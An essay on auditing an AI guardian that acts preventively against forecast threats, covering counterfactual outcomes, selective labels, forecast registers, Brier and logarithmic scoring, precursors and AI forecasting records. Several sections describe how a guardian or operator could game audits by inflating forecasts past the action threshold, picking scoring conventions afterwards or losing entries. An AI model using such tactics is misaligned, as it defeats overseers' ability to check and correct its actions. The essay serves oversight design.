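# Auditing preventive interventions by an AI guardian when the prevented event cannot be observed

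## Why a successful intervention and a needless one leave the same record

An AI guardian is an AI system with authority to act against threats that it forecasts, and with limited powers otherwise. It might block a shipment of laboratory equipment, lock a user out of a network or have the police detain someone. Each of these is a preventive intervention, an action taken because of a forecast and before the forecast harm has begun. People who give a system this authority will want to know afterwards whether it used the authority well. But if the guardian acts and nothing happens, either the action averted a disaster or no disaster was coming, and the two cases look identical from outside. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case had the guardian done otherwise, would settle the question, but nobody observes it.

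Versions of this problem existed before AI. Judges face one when they jail defendants before trial, and banks face one when they refuse loans. Much of the vocabulary for thinking about guardians comes from research on such decisions.

### Two proposals for a guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described a machine with general intelligence somewhat above human level, connected to worldwide surveillance systems and in control of a very large number of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than people remake the world, until humanity had worked out how to bring it about well. Within 200 years it would cede control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel's premises are that nobody can halt technology, that mass destruction keeps getting cheaper and easier, and that people are losing the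 capacity to watch for it. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a system that would prevent the Singularity forever.

One of the Nanny's built-in goals is to block any new technology that could interfere with its other goals, which include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. So it could stop a line of research because of what it expected the research to lead to. Goertzel also gives it a strong inhibition against actions whose results most people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and requires it to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. Neither check obliges it to show, after stopping a technology, that the technology would have done any damage. Goertzel calls the sketch highly simplified, so this may be a detail he left out. But in response to the worry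 that the Nanny might miss a dangerous invention, he compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, which leaves the people it supervises little role in an audit.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to building a Nanny AI on the grounds that making it safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. A good answer to this objection would not solve the audit problem, because a guardian with perfect intentions can still forecast badly.

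"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers how a state could use preventive policing if somebody discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction with ordinary materials. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind getting caught, so the state would need to intercept, with extremely high reliability, anyone who began preparing such an act. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and a human officer reviews suspicious feeds. The officer can question the wearer, send an inspector or a drone, and in a small fraction of cases order an arrest.

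This power is narrower than the Nanny's, since it covers only acts that nearly everybody condemns. But the threshold, the forecast probability above which the guardian acts, might be very low. Bostrom mentions several extreme measures that a frightened state could try, including locking people up whenever unreliable indicators put the chance of a city-destroying attempt above 1 per cent. He expects that after the loss of a few cities the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He gives no overall verdict on whether such powers would be good. If an auditor found that 99 in 100 detentions under the 1 per cent threshold were needless, the policy would be working as intended.

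Nobody has built either system. Narrower versions exist, such as OpenAI's referrals of some users to the police, and the evidence for them has the same gap.

### Four types of case

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for every case. Y(0) is the outcome if the guardian does nothing, and Y(1) is the outcome if it acts. Each equals 1 if the forecast harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Both are defined for the same case at the same moment, but only one ever happens. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

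Two outcomes with two possible values each give four types of case.

| Type of case | Y(0), guardian does nothing | Y(1), guardian acts | After action, looks the same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averted | 1 (harm) | 0 (no harm) | Needless |
| Needless | 0 (no harm) | 0 (no harm) | Averted |
| Failed | 1 (harm) | 1 (harm) | Harmful |
| Harmful | 0 (no harm) | 1 (harm) | Failed |

If the guardian acts and no harm follows, the action either averted harm or was needless. If it acts and harm follows, the action either failed to prevent the harm or provoked it, as when a police raid sets off violence that the suspect would never have started. If the guardian does not act and harm follows, acting would have either averted the harm or failed to prevent it. If it does not act and no harm follows, acting would have been either needless or harmful. In every case, an observer can rule out two of the four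 possibilities but cannot tell which of the other two is true.

Assuming that action never causes the harm it is meant to prevent (statisticians call this monotonicity) can help a little. This rules out the harmful type, so if the guardian acted and harm followed, the intervention must have failed. Cases where it acted and no harm followed remain just as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues treat the people whom an intervention would benefit as an unobserved group, and note that monotonicity can make quantities about that group possible to estimate. Estimating the group's size would still require knowing how often harm follows inaction in comparable cases, and a guardian that always acts on such cases never produces that data.

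"Needless" has a narrow meaning in this scheme, because Y tracks only the forecast harm. The table omits the harm of the intervention itself, such as a month in detention for someone who would have dropped his plot. The scheme also assumes that intervening in one case doesn't affect the outcomes of others, a condition that Liu and colleagues list as "no interference". Guardians will often violate this condition. Arresting one supplier might end three plots that the guardian had forecast separately, or frighten a fourth group into acting early, and then nobody can count averted events by adding up individual cases.

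### Selective labels and the preparedness paradox

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model is meant to predict. Labels are selective when the outcome is visible only for cases that received one particular decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, Alexander D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company, as a graduate student, that wanted to use machine learning to improve its small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a human officer had granted, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But there was no repayment record to check if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted.

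Liu and colleagues describe this problem in bail decisions, where a jailed defendant cannot fail to appear for trial, so nobody finds out whether he would have. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links the problem to verification bias, which has been known in medicine since at least 1983. Verification bias is the error in estimates of a test's accuracy that arises when only the patients whom doctors select get a definitive diagnosis.

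With a guardian in the loan officer's place, the auditor sees Y(0), the outcome without intervention, only in cases where the guardian did not act. The auditor can therefore find real threats that the guardian let through. The auditor can also partly evaluate a rule with a lower threshold, because Y(0) is on record for the extra cases in which that rule would have acted. A rule with a higher threshold would have held back in cases where Y(0) is missing, so the auditor cannot tell from the log how much harm would have followed. As a result, the auditor can show that a guardian intervened too little but can rarely show that it intervened too much, and an operator who corrects only visible mistakes will tend to keep lowering the threshold.

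How much an auditor can learn about missing outcomes depends on who decided and how. A judge, for example, may react to a defendant's manner, which isn't in the file. When decision-makers see more than the record holds, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only "partial identification", a range of possible answers. A single answer requires the stronger assumptions that missing outcomes resemble visible ones when the recorded facts match, and that every kind of case had some chance of being visible.

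The first assumption holds better for a guardian than for a judge because, as D'Amour points out, evaluators usually know exactly which inputs went into a decision that an AI system makes alone. The second holds less well. Courts have strict and lenient judges, so defendants with similar files can be jailed by one and released by another, but a single guardian with a single threshold acts on every case above it. Liu and colleagues call the missing condition overlap. Without it, the data contain no information about what a decision would have done in the kinds of cases that have no chance of receiving it. Getting that information requires something from outside the ordinary record, such as withholding action at random in a few cases.

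People also tend to conclude that a danger was small when precautions kept the damage small, because they can't see what would have happened otherwise. This mistake is called the preparedness paradox. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed, and some later accounts called the effort an overreaction. Levees can have a similar effect, since a long dry spell behind one persuades people that the land never floods, and they build on it.

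The paradox is a good reason not to infer from a quiet outcome that an action was needless, but it doesn't support inferring that the action was needed. Needless precautions are also followed by quiet outcomes, and the operator of a guardian that had never averted anything could cite the year 2000 as easily as anyone else.

Statistical models can make the same mistake. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that models trained on recorded outcomes, without accounting for who received help, systematically underestimate the risk of the high-risk people who would respond best to help. Retraining a guardian on its own log without accounting for its interventions could cause the same error. The log would show alarming cases that ended quietly, and the new model would treat similar cases as safe, even if the earlier ones ended quietly only because the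 guardian stepped in.

### Hazards that stay visible and hazards that go away

Some preventive actions leave much better evidence. Evacuating a city doesn't affect the hurricane itself, so inspectors can later see which streets flooded and how deep the water was. The number of lives saved is still an estimate, but nobody has to guess whether the storm hit. If the storm turns out to sea instead, everyone can see that the evacuation was needless.

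Unlike a hurricane warning, an arrest can prevent the predicted event. While the suspected attacker is in a cell, the attack does not take place, so nobody can check whether it would have.

Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish outcomes that depend on the decision from outcomes that don't. An evacuation order doesn't affect a hurricane's path, while an arrest strongly affects what the suspect does next. Here the distinction has to apply to the hazard, since the number of dead depends on the decision in both cases. An auditor would therefore ask whether the action changed the hazard or only moved people out of its way. Only removing the hazard hides what would have happened otherwise thoroughly enough to make a guardian hard to audit.

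Many actions fall in between. Guards at a stadium don't prevent an attacker from coming, but the sight of them may deter him, and then it looks as if he was never interested. A guardian that quarantines a malicious program before its trigger date has removed the hazard, but it can keep a copy for others to run in isolation. Where two responses protect people about equally well, there is a case for choosing the one that leaves the hazard visible, because someone will learn from it. I doubt that this choice comes up often for the threats behind the two proposals. No city can evacuate ahead of a plot with no known date or target, and letting a dangerous technology mature to see what it does would allow the danger that the intervention is meant to prevent.

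### Five questions for an audit

"Was the intervention justified?" runs together at least five questions, and they need different evidence.

- Were the forecasts accurate? This is a question about a long run of forecasts, for instance whether harm follows about four times in ten, absent any action, where the guardian put the chance at 0.40. No single case can answer it.
- Was the action necessary? Necessity is the claim that the harm would have occurred without the intervention, so that Y(0) = 1 in this particular case. For an acted case with a removed hazard, it is the hidden outcome itself.
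- Did it work? That takes Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 together. Harm after an action shows that the action did not prevent it. Quiet after an action is compatible with success and with there having been nothing to prevent.
- Would less have sufficed? A warning or a closer watch has a potential outcome of its own, which stays hidden if the guardian went straight to an arrest. The question has a counterpart in American bail practice, where guidance that Liu and colleagues quote asks for the least restrictive release conditions that reasonably protect the court date and the public.
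- Was it reasonable on the evidence then available? The answer doesn't depend on any potential outcome, only on what the guardian knew, what it could have found out in time, and what was at stake.

Whether an intervention was justified is a separate question from whether it was needed. Suppose there is a 0.40 chance that a suspect will bomb a full stadium. Arresting him may be reasonable even if, unknown to anyone, he had lost his nerve the night before and the arrest was needless. A guardian that chose names at random and happened to arrest a real plotter would have made a necessary and successful arrest without justification. If a guardian acts on hundreds of threats that each have a 0.40 chance of happening, about 60 percent of its interventions will be needless even though its forecasts are accurate.

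An auditor with access to the guardian's inputs can learn a lot about whether an action was reasonable, and can check the accuracy of at least those forecasts on which nobody acted. It is much harder to establish whether the action was necessary, which is also what an operator most wants to claim. Evidence of reasonableness or accuracy is therefore likely to be offered in place of evidence of necessity.

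### A guardian with 10,000 forecasts a year

An invented example shows how large the gap is. A guardian makes 10,000 no-action forecasts a year, each giving the probability of the harm if the guardian does nothing.

| | Cases | Mean no-action forecast | Events expected without action | Outcome without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 9,800 | 0.005 | 49 | Visible |
| Acted on | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | Hidden |

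The event does not occur after any of the 200 interventions, so Y(1) = 0 in every acted case. This rules out the failed and harmful types, and each intervention must have been either averted or needless. The guardian multiplies 200 by 0.40 and claims 80 averted events. Its estimate implies that about 120 interventions were needless, but it cannot identify which ones.

If the forecasts were right and the cases independent of one another, then in 95 years out of 100 the true number of averted events would fall between about 66 and 94. The range is this narrow because the calculation assumes the forecasts are right, which is what the audit is supposed to check.

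When the outcomes without intervention can't be observed, the best anyone can do is the kind of reasoning that D'Amour explains for loans, assuming first that every unseen case would have turned out badly and then that none would. If the guardian acted 200 times in a year, the record of those cases allows any number of averted events from 0 to 200. If exactly 49 events occurred among the cases left alone, and the cases didn't affect one another, a year with no interventions would have brought between 49 and 249 events, a range as wide as the number of times the guardian acted.

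Two guardians could file this same record with different results. In one case, the true chance of harm where the guardian intervened was 0.005, no higher than in the cases it left alone, and its 200 interventions averted about one event. In the other, the true chance was 0.90, and the interventions averted about 180. More years of the same evidence would not distinguish them. After a decade, the record would contain 2,000 interventions followed by no harm and a claim of 800 averted events, and it would be consistent with any number from 0 to 2,000.

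## Registering forecasts before acting and scoring them afterwards

The guardian in the example claimed 80 averted events by multiplying its 200 interventions by its own forecast of 0.40. How far to trust that figure depends on how accurate its forecasts are. They can be tested by having the guardian record every forecast before acting and give the list to somebody else, then scoring each forecast when its period ends. This register can't recover Y(0) for a man who has already been detained. But it can show how accurate the guardian's forecasts were in the cases where it didn't intervene, and it can be used to test some of the facts the guardian relied on when it did.

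### What an entry has to contain

Suppose a guardian expects a man to bomb a railway station and wants the police to arrest him. Before the arrest it files an entry:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A bomb set off by the suspect or his associates injures at least one person in the city |
| Time window | 1 to 30 March |
| No-action forecast | 0.90 |
| Forecast with action | 0.05, if police arrest the suspect today |
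| Precursor | At least 2 kg of explosive in the garage he rents: 0.95 |

A precursor is a fact that should already hold if the threat is real, and that people can check even after an intervention.

The entry should be worded so that a stranger can decide whether the event happened. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) lists among the rules for testing a forecast that success or failure must be easy to determine without further interpretation. "An attack is likely in the near future" fails this rule. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that in about 20 per cent of those with a numeric probability, nobody could say clearly whether the event had occurred, usually because the analyst had worded the forecast too loosely.

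The guardian also has to file entries for the threats it leaves alone, because those are the only cases in which its forecast of what would happen without action can be checked against what did happen. If it must act within seconds, software can write the entry before the guardian acts.

Somebody other than the guardian's operator should hold the register. A good working model is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group that tests forecasts against earthquakes that occur after the forecasts are made. In its Californian experiment, research groups handed over their code, and a testing centre installed it and ran it every day without them (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*). Each forecast started at midnight and could use only earthquakes recorded before then.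 Modellers have to specify their forecasts "with zero degrees of freedom" (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*). Everyone agrees beforehand on the region, the statistical tests and the earthquake catalogue used to determine the outcomes. CSEP also keeps the original forecasts so that any scientist can re-run the experiment with different tests (*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, 2024).

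The closest equivalent for a guardian would be an outside body that runs a copy of the forecasting model on the same inputs. An operator with secret sources would find this hard to accept, and entries about live plots would need to stay sealed for a time. It would be simpler for the guardian to send each entry to the outside body before acting, which would still prevent anyone from rewriting a forecast afterwards. Entries could go missing under either arrangement. CSEP permanently lost some of its forecasts when its systems failed. Nobody suspects that this was deliberate, but a guardian's operator could have a motive for losing entries. The auditor should therefore count every intervention without an entry as a failure of the register.

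Scoring takes place when the time window closes, for every entry, whether or not anything happened.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

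| Forecast | Brier, event | Brier, no event | Log, event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.00003 | 5.30 | 0.005 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster does best, on average, by stating its true belief. If a guardian believes the chance of harm is 0.40 and says so, its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If it claims 0.90 to make the threat sound worse, the expected score is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. The same exaggeration worsens its expected logarithmic score from 0.67 to 1.42.

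The Brier and logarithmic scores can give very different results for rare events. Suppose the guardian in the example assigned a probability of exactly 0.005 to harm in each of the 9,800 cases it left alone, and 49 of those cases ended in harm. Its mean Brier score would be 0.004975. A guardian that assigned zero every time would score 0.005, which is practically the same, even though it had declared 49 real attacks impossible. The logarithmic score separates the two guardians, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens.

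This matters for a system whose job is to stop catastrophes. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that an analyst could have the best record in a forecasting tournament even if their only mistake was about World War III. They also object that the Brier score penalises overprediction and underprediction equally, although missing a big event usually does more harm. An auditor could partly address this by also reporting the logarithmic score, but that has the opposite weakness, since one surprise can outweigh thousands of good forecasts. Neither score measures the harm a mistake does, which is better considered when choosing the threshold for acting, because somebody has to weigh missed attacks against needless arrests at that point anyway.

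### Calibration and the ability to rank cases

An average score combines calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ranking, which forecasters usually call discrimination, is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that end in harm.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to rank cases by risk, and can rank them well without being calibrated. Suppose that harm follows in 10 of 100 cases. A forecaster who says 0.10 every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding whom to investigate. Another forecaster says 0.02 for each of the 10 harmful cases and 0.01 for the other 90. These forecasts rank the cases perfectly, but a guardian using them with a threshold of 0.20 would never act. The Brier scores are 0.090 and 0.096, where lower is better, so the forecaster who can't distinguish between cases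 scores slightly better.

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* describes doctors with roughly the second problem. They gave their own trials an average 59.6 per cent probability of succeeding on the main outcome, and 43.3 per cent succeeded. A randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 77 per cent of the time (the area under the ROC curve), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But their mean Brier score was 0.25, the same as forecasting 50 per cent for every trial.

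The Canadian analysts did well on both counts. Mandel and Barnes took 1,514 forecasts from internal reports that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had put a number on each, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and outside experts established what had happened. In 94 per cent of cases the forecast was on the correct side of one half, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.940. The mean Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split it with a standard formula:

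Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first term is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency of events. Good ranking lowers the score from there, and bad calibration raises it. The remaining calibration error was mostly underconfidence. For example, the analysts said 7.5 out of 10 when 9 would have been justified.

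Tetlock and Mellers suspected that the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, and 96 per cent looked less than a year ahead. Experts had sorted the questions by difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could affect their judgement. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were codable, and again found very good calibration and discrimination along with underconfidence. It found no support for easy topics as the main explanation for the good results, but it doesn't show how the same analysts would do on questions chosen for being hard.

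The bigger problem with applying the study to a guardian is that the analysts had a different task. A variance of 0.240 means that the events they forecast happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts of events with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which made up 15 per cent of the judgements in the reports. A guardian's forecast of what will happen if it doesn't act has this form. The analysts also did not intervene in the events they forecast, whereas a guardian does. This makes a guardian more like the physicians with whom Mandel and Barnes contrast the analysts, who may be overconfident but are unlikely to question their forecasts when the patient recovers.

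### Scores after an intervention

Suppose the police arrest the man with the garage, and March passes quietly. If the auditor records "no event", the guardian's 0.90 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, which is terrible. If the auditor records "averted" and sets the outcome to 1, the same forecast scores 0.01, which is excellent. No observation favours either record, so the score depends entirely on the auditor's convention.

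Each convention also rewards bad forecasts. If acted cases count as averted events, the guardian scores best by stating 0.99 whenever it is going to act. If they count as non-events, it scores best by stating a probability near zero for a threat it is about to stop, and an honest guardian gets its worst scores for stopping the attacks it was surest about. Leaving acted cases out of the score lets the guardian keep any doubtful forecast off its record by acting on it. Letting the operator choose after the fact would be worst. A forecast of 0.40 scores better as a non-event (0.16) than as an averted event (0.36), so an operator who wanted a good average would count forecasts above 0.5 as averted events and those below 0.5 as non-events.

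The forecast with action has no such problem, because Y(1) can be observed after an arrest. The guardian put the chance of a bombing at 0.05 if police arrested the man. They arrested him and no bombing followed, so the forecast scored 0.0025. The same forecast would have received the same score if police had arrested someone harmless.

That leaves the no-action forecasts in the cases the guardian left alone, which look very good in the example. But good calibration at 0.005 does not show that the guardian's forecasts of 0.40 are also right, because the nearly useless guardian and the effective one compared earlier would have the same excellent record below the threshold. High forecasts may also depend on different evidence, such as an informant's word or an intercepted message, and the guardian may misjudge that evidence in ways that never show up in routine cases.

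Earthquake models that forecast well in ordinary conditions have failed in unusual ones. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 51,625 forecasts from 27 models, collected by CSEP between August 2007 and August 2018. During a calm stretch of January 2018, more than 80 per cent of the available models adequately forecast the daily number of earthquakes. On the days when four major sequences began, every model forecast too few. Bayona and colleagues call this a major limitation of such models, which will generally give a large earthquake a low probability on the day it happens unless seismic activity is already unusually high. The Canadian analysts' calibration also varied with the difficulty of the question. They were more underconfident at probabilities below one half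 on harder questions, and at probabilities above one half on easier ones.

An auditor could fit a curve to the guardian's record at low probabilities and extend it to 0.40. This might give a decent guess if the guardian leaves many cases alone at 0.15 or 0.20, just under its threshold. In the example, however, nearly all the evidence lies close to 0.005, so the curve would have to extend far beyond most of the data.

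### Scoring precursors

The auditor can score forecasts about precursors even in cases where the guardian intervened. The guardian put the chance that police would find 2 kg of explosive in the garage at 0.95, so its Brier score is 0.0025 if they find it and 0.90 if they don't. After 200 interventions with several precursors each, the auditor can check calibration and ranking on hundreds of facts that could still be observed after the arrests. A guardian that invents threats or badly misreads its evidence should score poorly.

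The precursors have to be things that would be surprising if the threat were not real. "The suspect owns a telephone" would come true almost every time and be worth nothing. To see how much a precursor is worth, take a case with a no-action forecast of 0.40, and suppose that the precursor is present in 95 per cent of cases in which harm would follow and in 30 per cent of those in which it would not. Finding it raises the probability of harm to

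(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.68

If the precursor is absent, the probability falls to about 0.05. With these numbers, a missing precursor is much stronger evidence that the intervention was needless than a confirmed precursor is that it was necessary. Failing to find the precursor is weaker evidence than its actual absence, because the explosive may be in another garage.

The 30 per cent figure is the hard one to estimate because it describes people who would have done no harm, and nobody can identify them among the cases where the guardian acted. The auditor would need to look for the same precursors in cases where the guardian did not act and no harm followed. This may be feasible for something like a purchase in a bank record, but searching the garages of people whom nobody suspects would be illegal in most places.

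A damning precursor doesn't prove that the harm would have followed. Even if the man had the explosive, he might have lost his nerve, built a bomb that didn't work, or told a brother who talked him out of it. If an attack was impossible without the explosive, the guardian's 0.90 forecast is roughly the product of a 0.95 chance that he had it and a 0.95 chance that, if he did, he would have used it within the month. Scoring the precursor tests only the first probability. If only half of the people with explosives in a garage carry out an attack within a month, the right no-action forecast was about 0.48, but a guardian that always forecast 0.90 could still score well on precursors.

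Seismology has a long history of precursors that looked convincing in hindsight. According to Bayona and colleagues, many peer-reviewed studies suggest that signals before large earthquakes could be routinely observable, but these studies rely heavily on past earthquakes, and their conclusions need independent tests on future ones. A guardian's operator could make the same mistake by searching a suspect's home after an arrest and presenting anything found there as the warning sign. Registration prevents this because only the precursors named in the entry before the arrest are counted.

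Precursor scoring is therefore a useful test of how accurately the guardian assesses the current situation, but a poor test of how well it predicts what people will do next, which for many threats may be the more uncertain part.

### Reviews that start from a disaster

People usually review forecasts after a disaster, when they ask who predicted it, rather than on a schedule. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if forecasters face scrutiny only when a catastrophe occurs, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

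Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, most of them between −2 and 2. They compared a "perfect" forecaster, who uses everything that could be known in advance about each case, with an "extremist", who has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Across all observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. When only the highest 5 per cent of observations were scored, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. This reversal happens only when events are hard to predict. If the available information nearly determines the outcome, the perfect forecaster does better even on the extreme observations.

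Giving disasters extra weight in the score causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose that a forecast followed by an attack counts *w* times as much as one followed by nothing. A guardian with a true belief of *p* then minimises its expected Brier or logarithmic score by stating

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 100, a guardian that believes 0.005 should state 0.33. As *w* grows, the best statement approaches 1.

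The threat of prosecution can give human forecasters a strong reason to sound more alarmed than the evidence justifies. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Lerch and colleagues describe the trial as being about the failure to warn the public. In 2015 Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

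A guardian has even more room to exaggerate. If a seismologist predicts disaster every week, critics can count the weeks without one. But if a guardian exaggerates a forecast enough to cross its threshold for acting, it intervenes, and nobody can observe the outcome that would have exposed the exaggeration. Reviewing only the disasters adds to the pressure to intervene more, because most of them will be in cases the guardian left alone. Tetlock and Mellers describe intelligence agencies reacting to blame in this way, changing how readily they raise an alarm without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

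An auditor should group entries by what the guardian forecast, never by what happened. For example, the auditor can take every entry with a forecast between 0.01 and 0.02 and check whether between 1 and 2 per cent of them ended in harm. Grouping by outcome misleads even when nobody is cheating. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that when only extreme events are examined, the forecasts for them will seem too mild even if the forecaster is well calibrated. A good forecaster will have given 0.01 to some events that occurred, because about 1 in 100 such events do occur. After an attack, the auditor should therefore check how the other entries with similar forecasts turned out.

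Auditors who care mainly about extremes can also use weighted scores that remain proper. In the simulation, these scores restored the perfect forecaster to first place. But Lerch and colleagues found that they had little advantage over ordinary scores, and in some tests the unweighted logarithmic score was much better at detecting the worse forecaster.

### How many cases rare events demand

Suppose a guardian claims that a certain class of threats, if left alone, leads to harm less than once in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 2,995. It therefore takes about 3,000 cases without harm to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, or about 4,700 cases if one of them leads to harm. When no harm occurs in *n* cases, the upper 95 per cent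 confidence limit on the rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

The guardian in the example leaves 9,800 cases alone each year, so if all of them belonged to this class, it could collect 3,000 in about four months. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would need some 300,000 quiet cases, which would take about 30 years. No register can test claims about the rarest catastrophes. Forecasts in the middle of the range need far fewer cases. About 370 visible outcomes would be enough to estimate a frequency near 0.40 to within 5 percentage points. The guardian acts on that many threats in less than two years, but it cannot observe what would have happened if it had not acted.

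These figures assume that the cases are independent, but earthquakes are not, because one can set off others. Bayona and colleagues tested whether each of 21 models had forecast the right total number of earthquakes in California over eleven years, when there were 597 of magnitude 3.95 or more. Two models passed under the Poisson distribution, which suits independent events, and 20 passed under a negative binomial distribution, which allows for clusters. The preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, had reported that about one-quarter of the models agreed with the same total. Bayona and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the negative binomial distribution, since it is more realistic, but it also makes the test easier to pass because it accepts a wider range of totals.

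Plots come in clusters, and five attacks planned by one network may give an auditor little more information than one attack would. The guardian's operator and its auditor would have to agree on how to count such attacks before seeing the results. Otherwise, each will find a defensible statistical reason to use the method that favors its own side.

Clusters of events can also make a crude rule look effective. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) considers a rule that predicts, after every earthquake above a certain size, another of at least that size within 21 days and 50 km. In some standard tests that compare predictions with randomly shuffled earthquake times, this rule would appear to do far better than chance. A guardian that raised its forecasts wherever an attack had just happened would look skilful for the same reason, so the auditor should compare its scores with those of a simple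 rule as well as with guessing.

Even a careful register may contain almost nothing to score for the most dangerous events. In *Supplementary material to Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues had seven earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in one comparison period and six in another. Schorlemmer and colleagues call the lack of data the main limitation in testing earthquake forecasts. They add that a single earthquake can refute a model that gave it zero probability, but that, strictly, a 50-year forecast cannot be judged successful until the 50 years have passed.

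### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

AI systems were clearly worse forecasters than the best people until recently. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between bots and professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The bots trailed in all four, by the widest margin in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

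By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices and conflict statistics, with questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results do not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. On 5 September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

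There are reasonable objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them statistically, a method the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the criticism is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, human or AI, had beaten the price they were given. A system that copied the market would therefore have looked very good. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm and expects the machines to keep improving, argues that tournament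 wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head comparisons.

The best AI systems now seem to be roughly as good as the best people on the kind of question used in forecasting contests. An objection to AI guardians based on machines' poor forecasting would have been strong in 2025 but is weak now.

It is much less clear how far this carries over to a guardian's forecasts. The contests can score only questions that have resolved, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* observed in March that the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were skewed towards the shortest time horizons. The same difficulty affects human forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored people who had forecast long-term dangers to humanity in 2022, but could score them only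 on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on these questions, so the scores give little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks.

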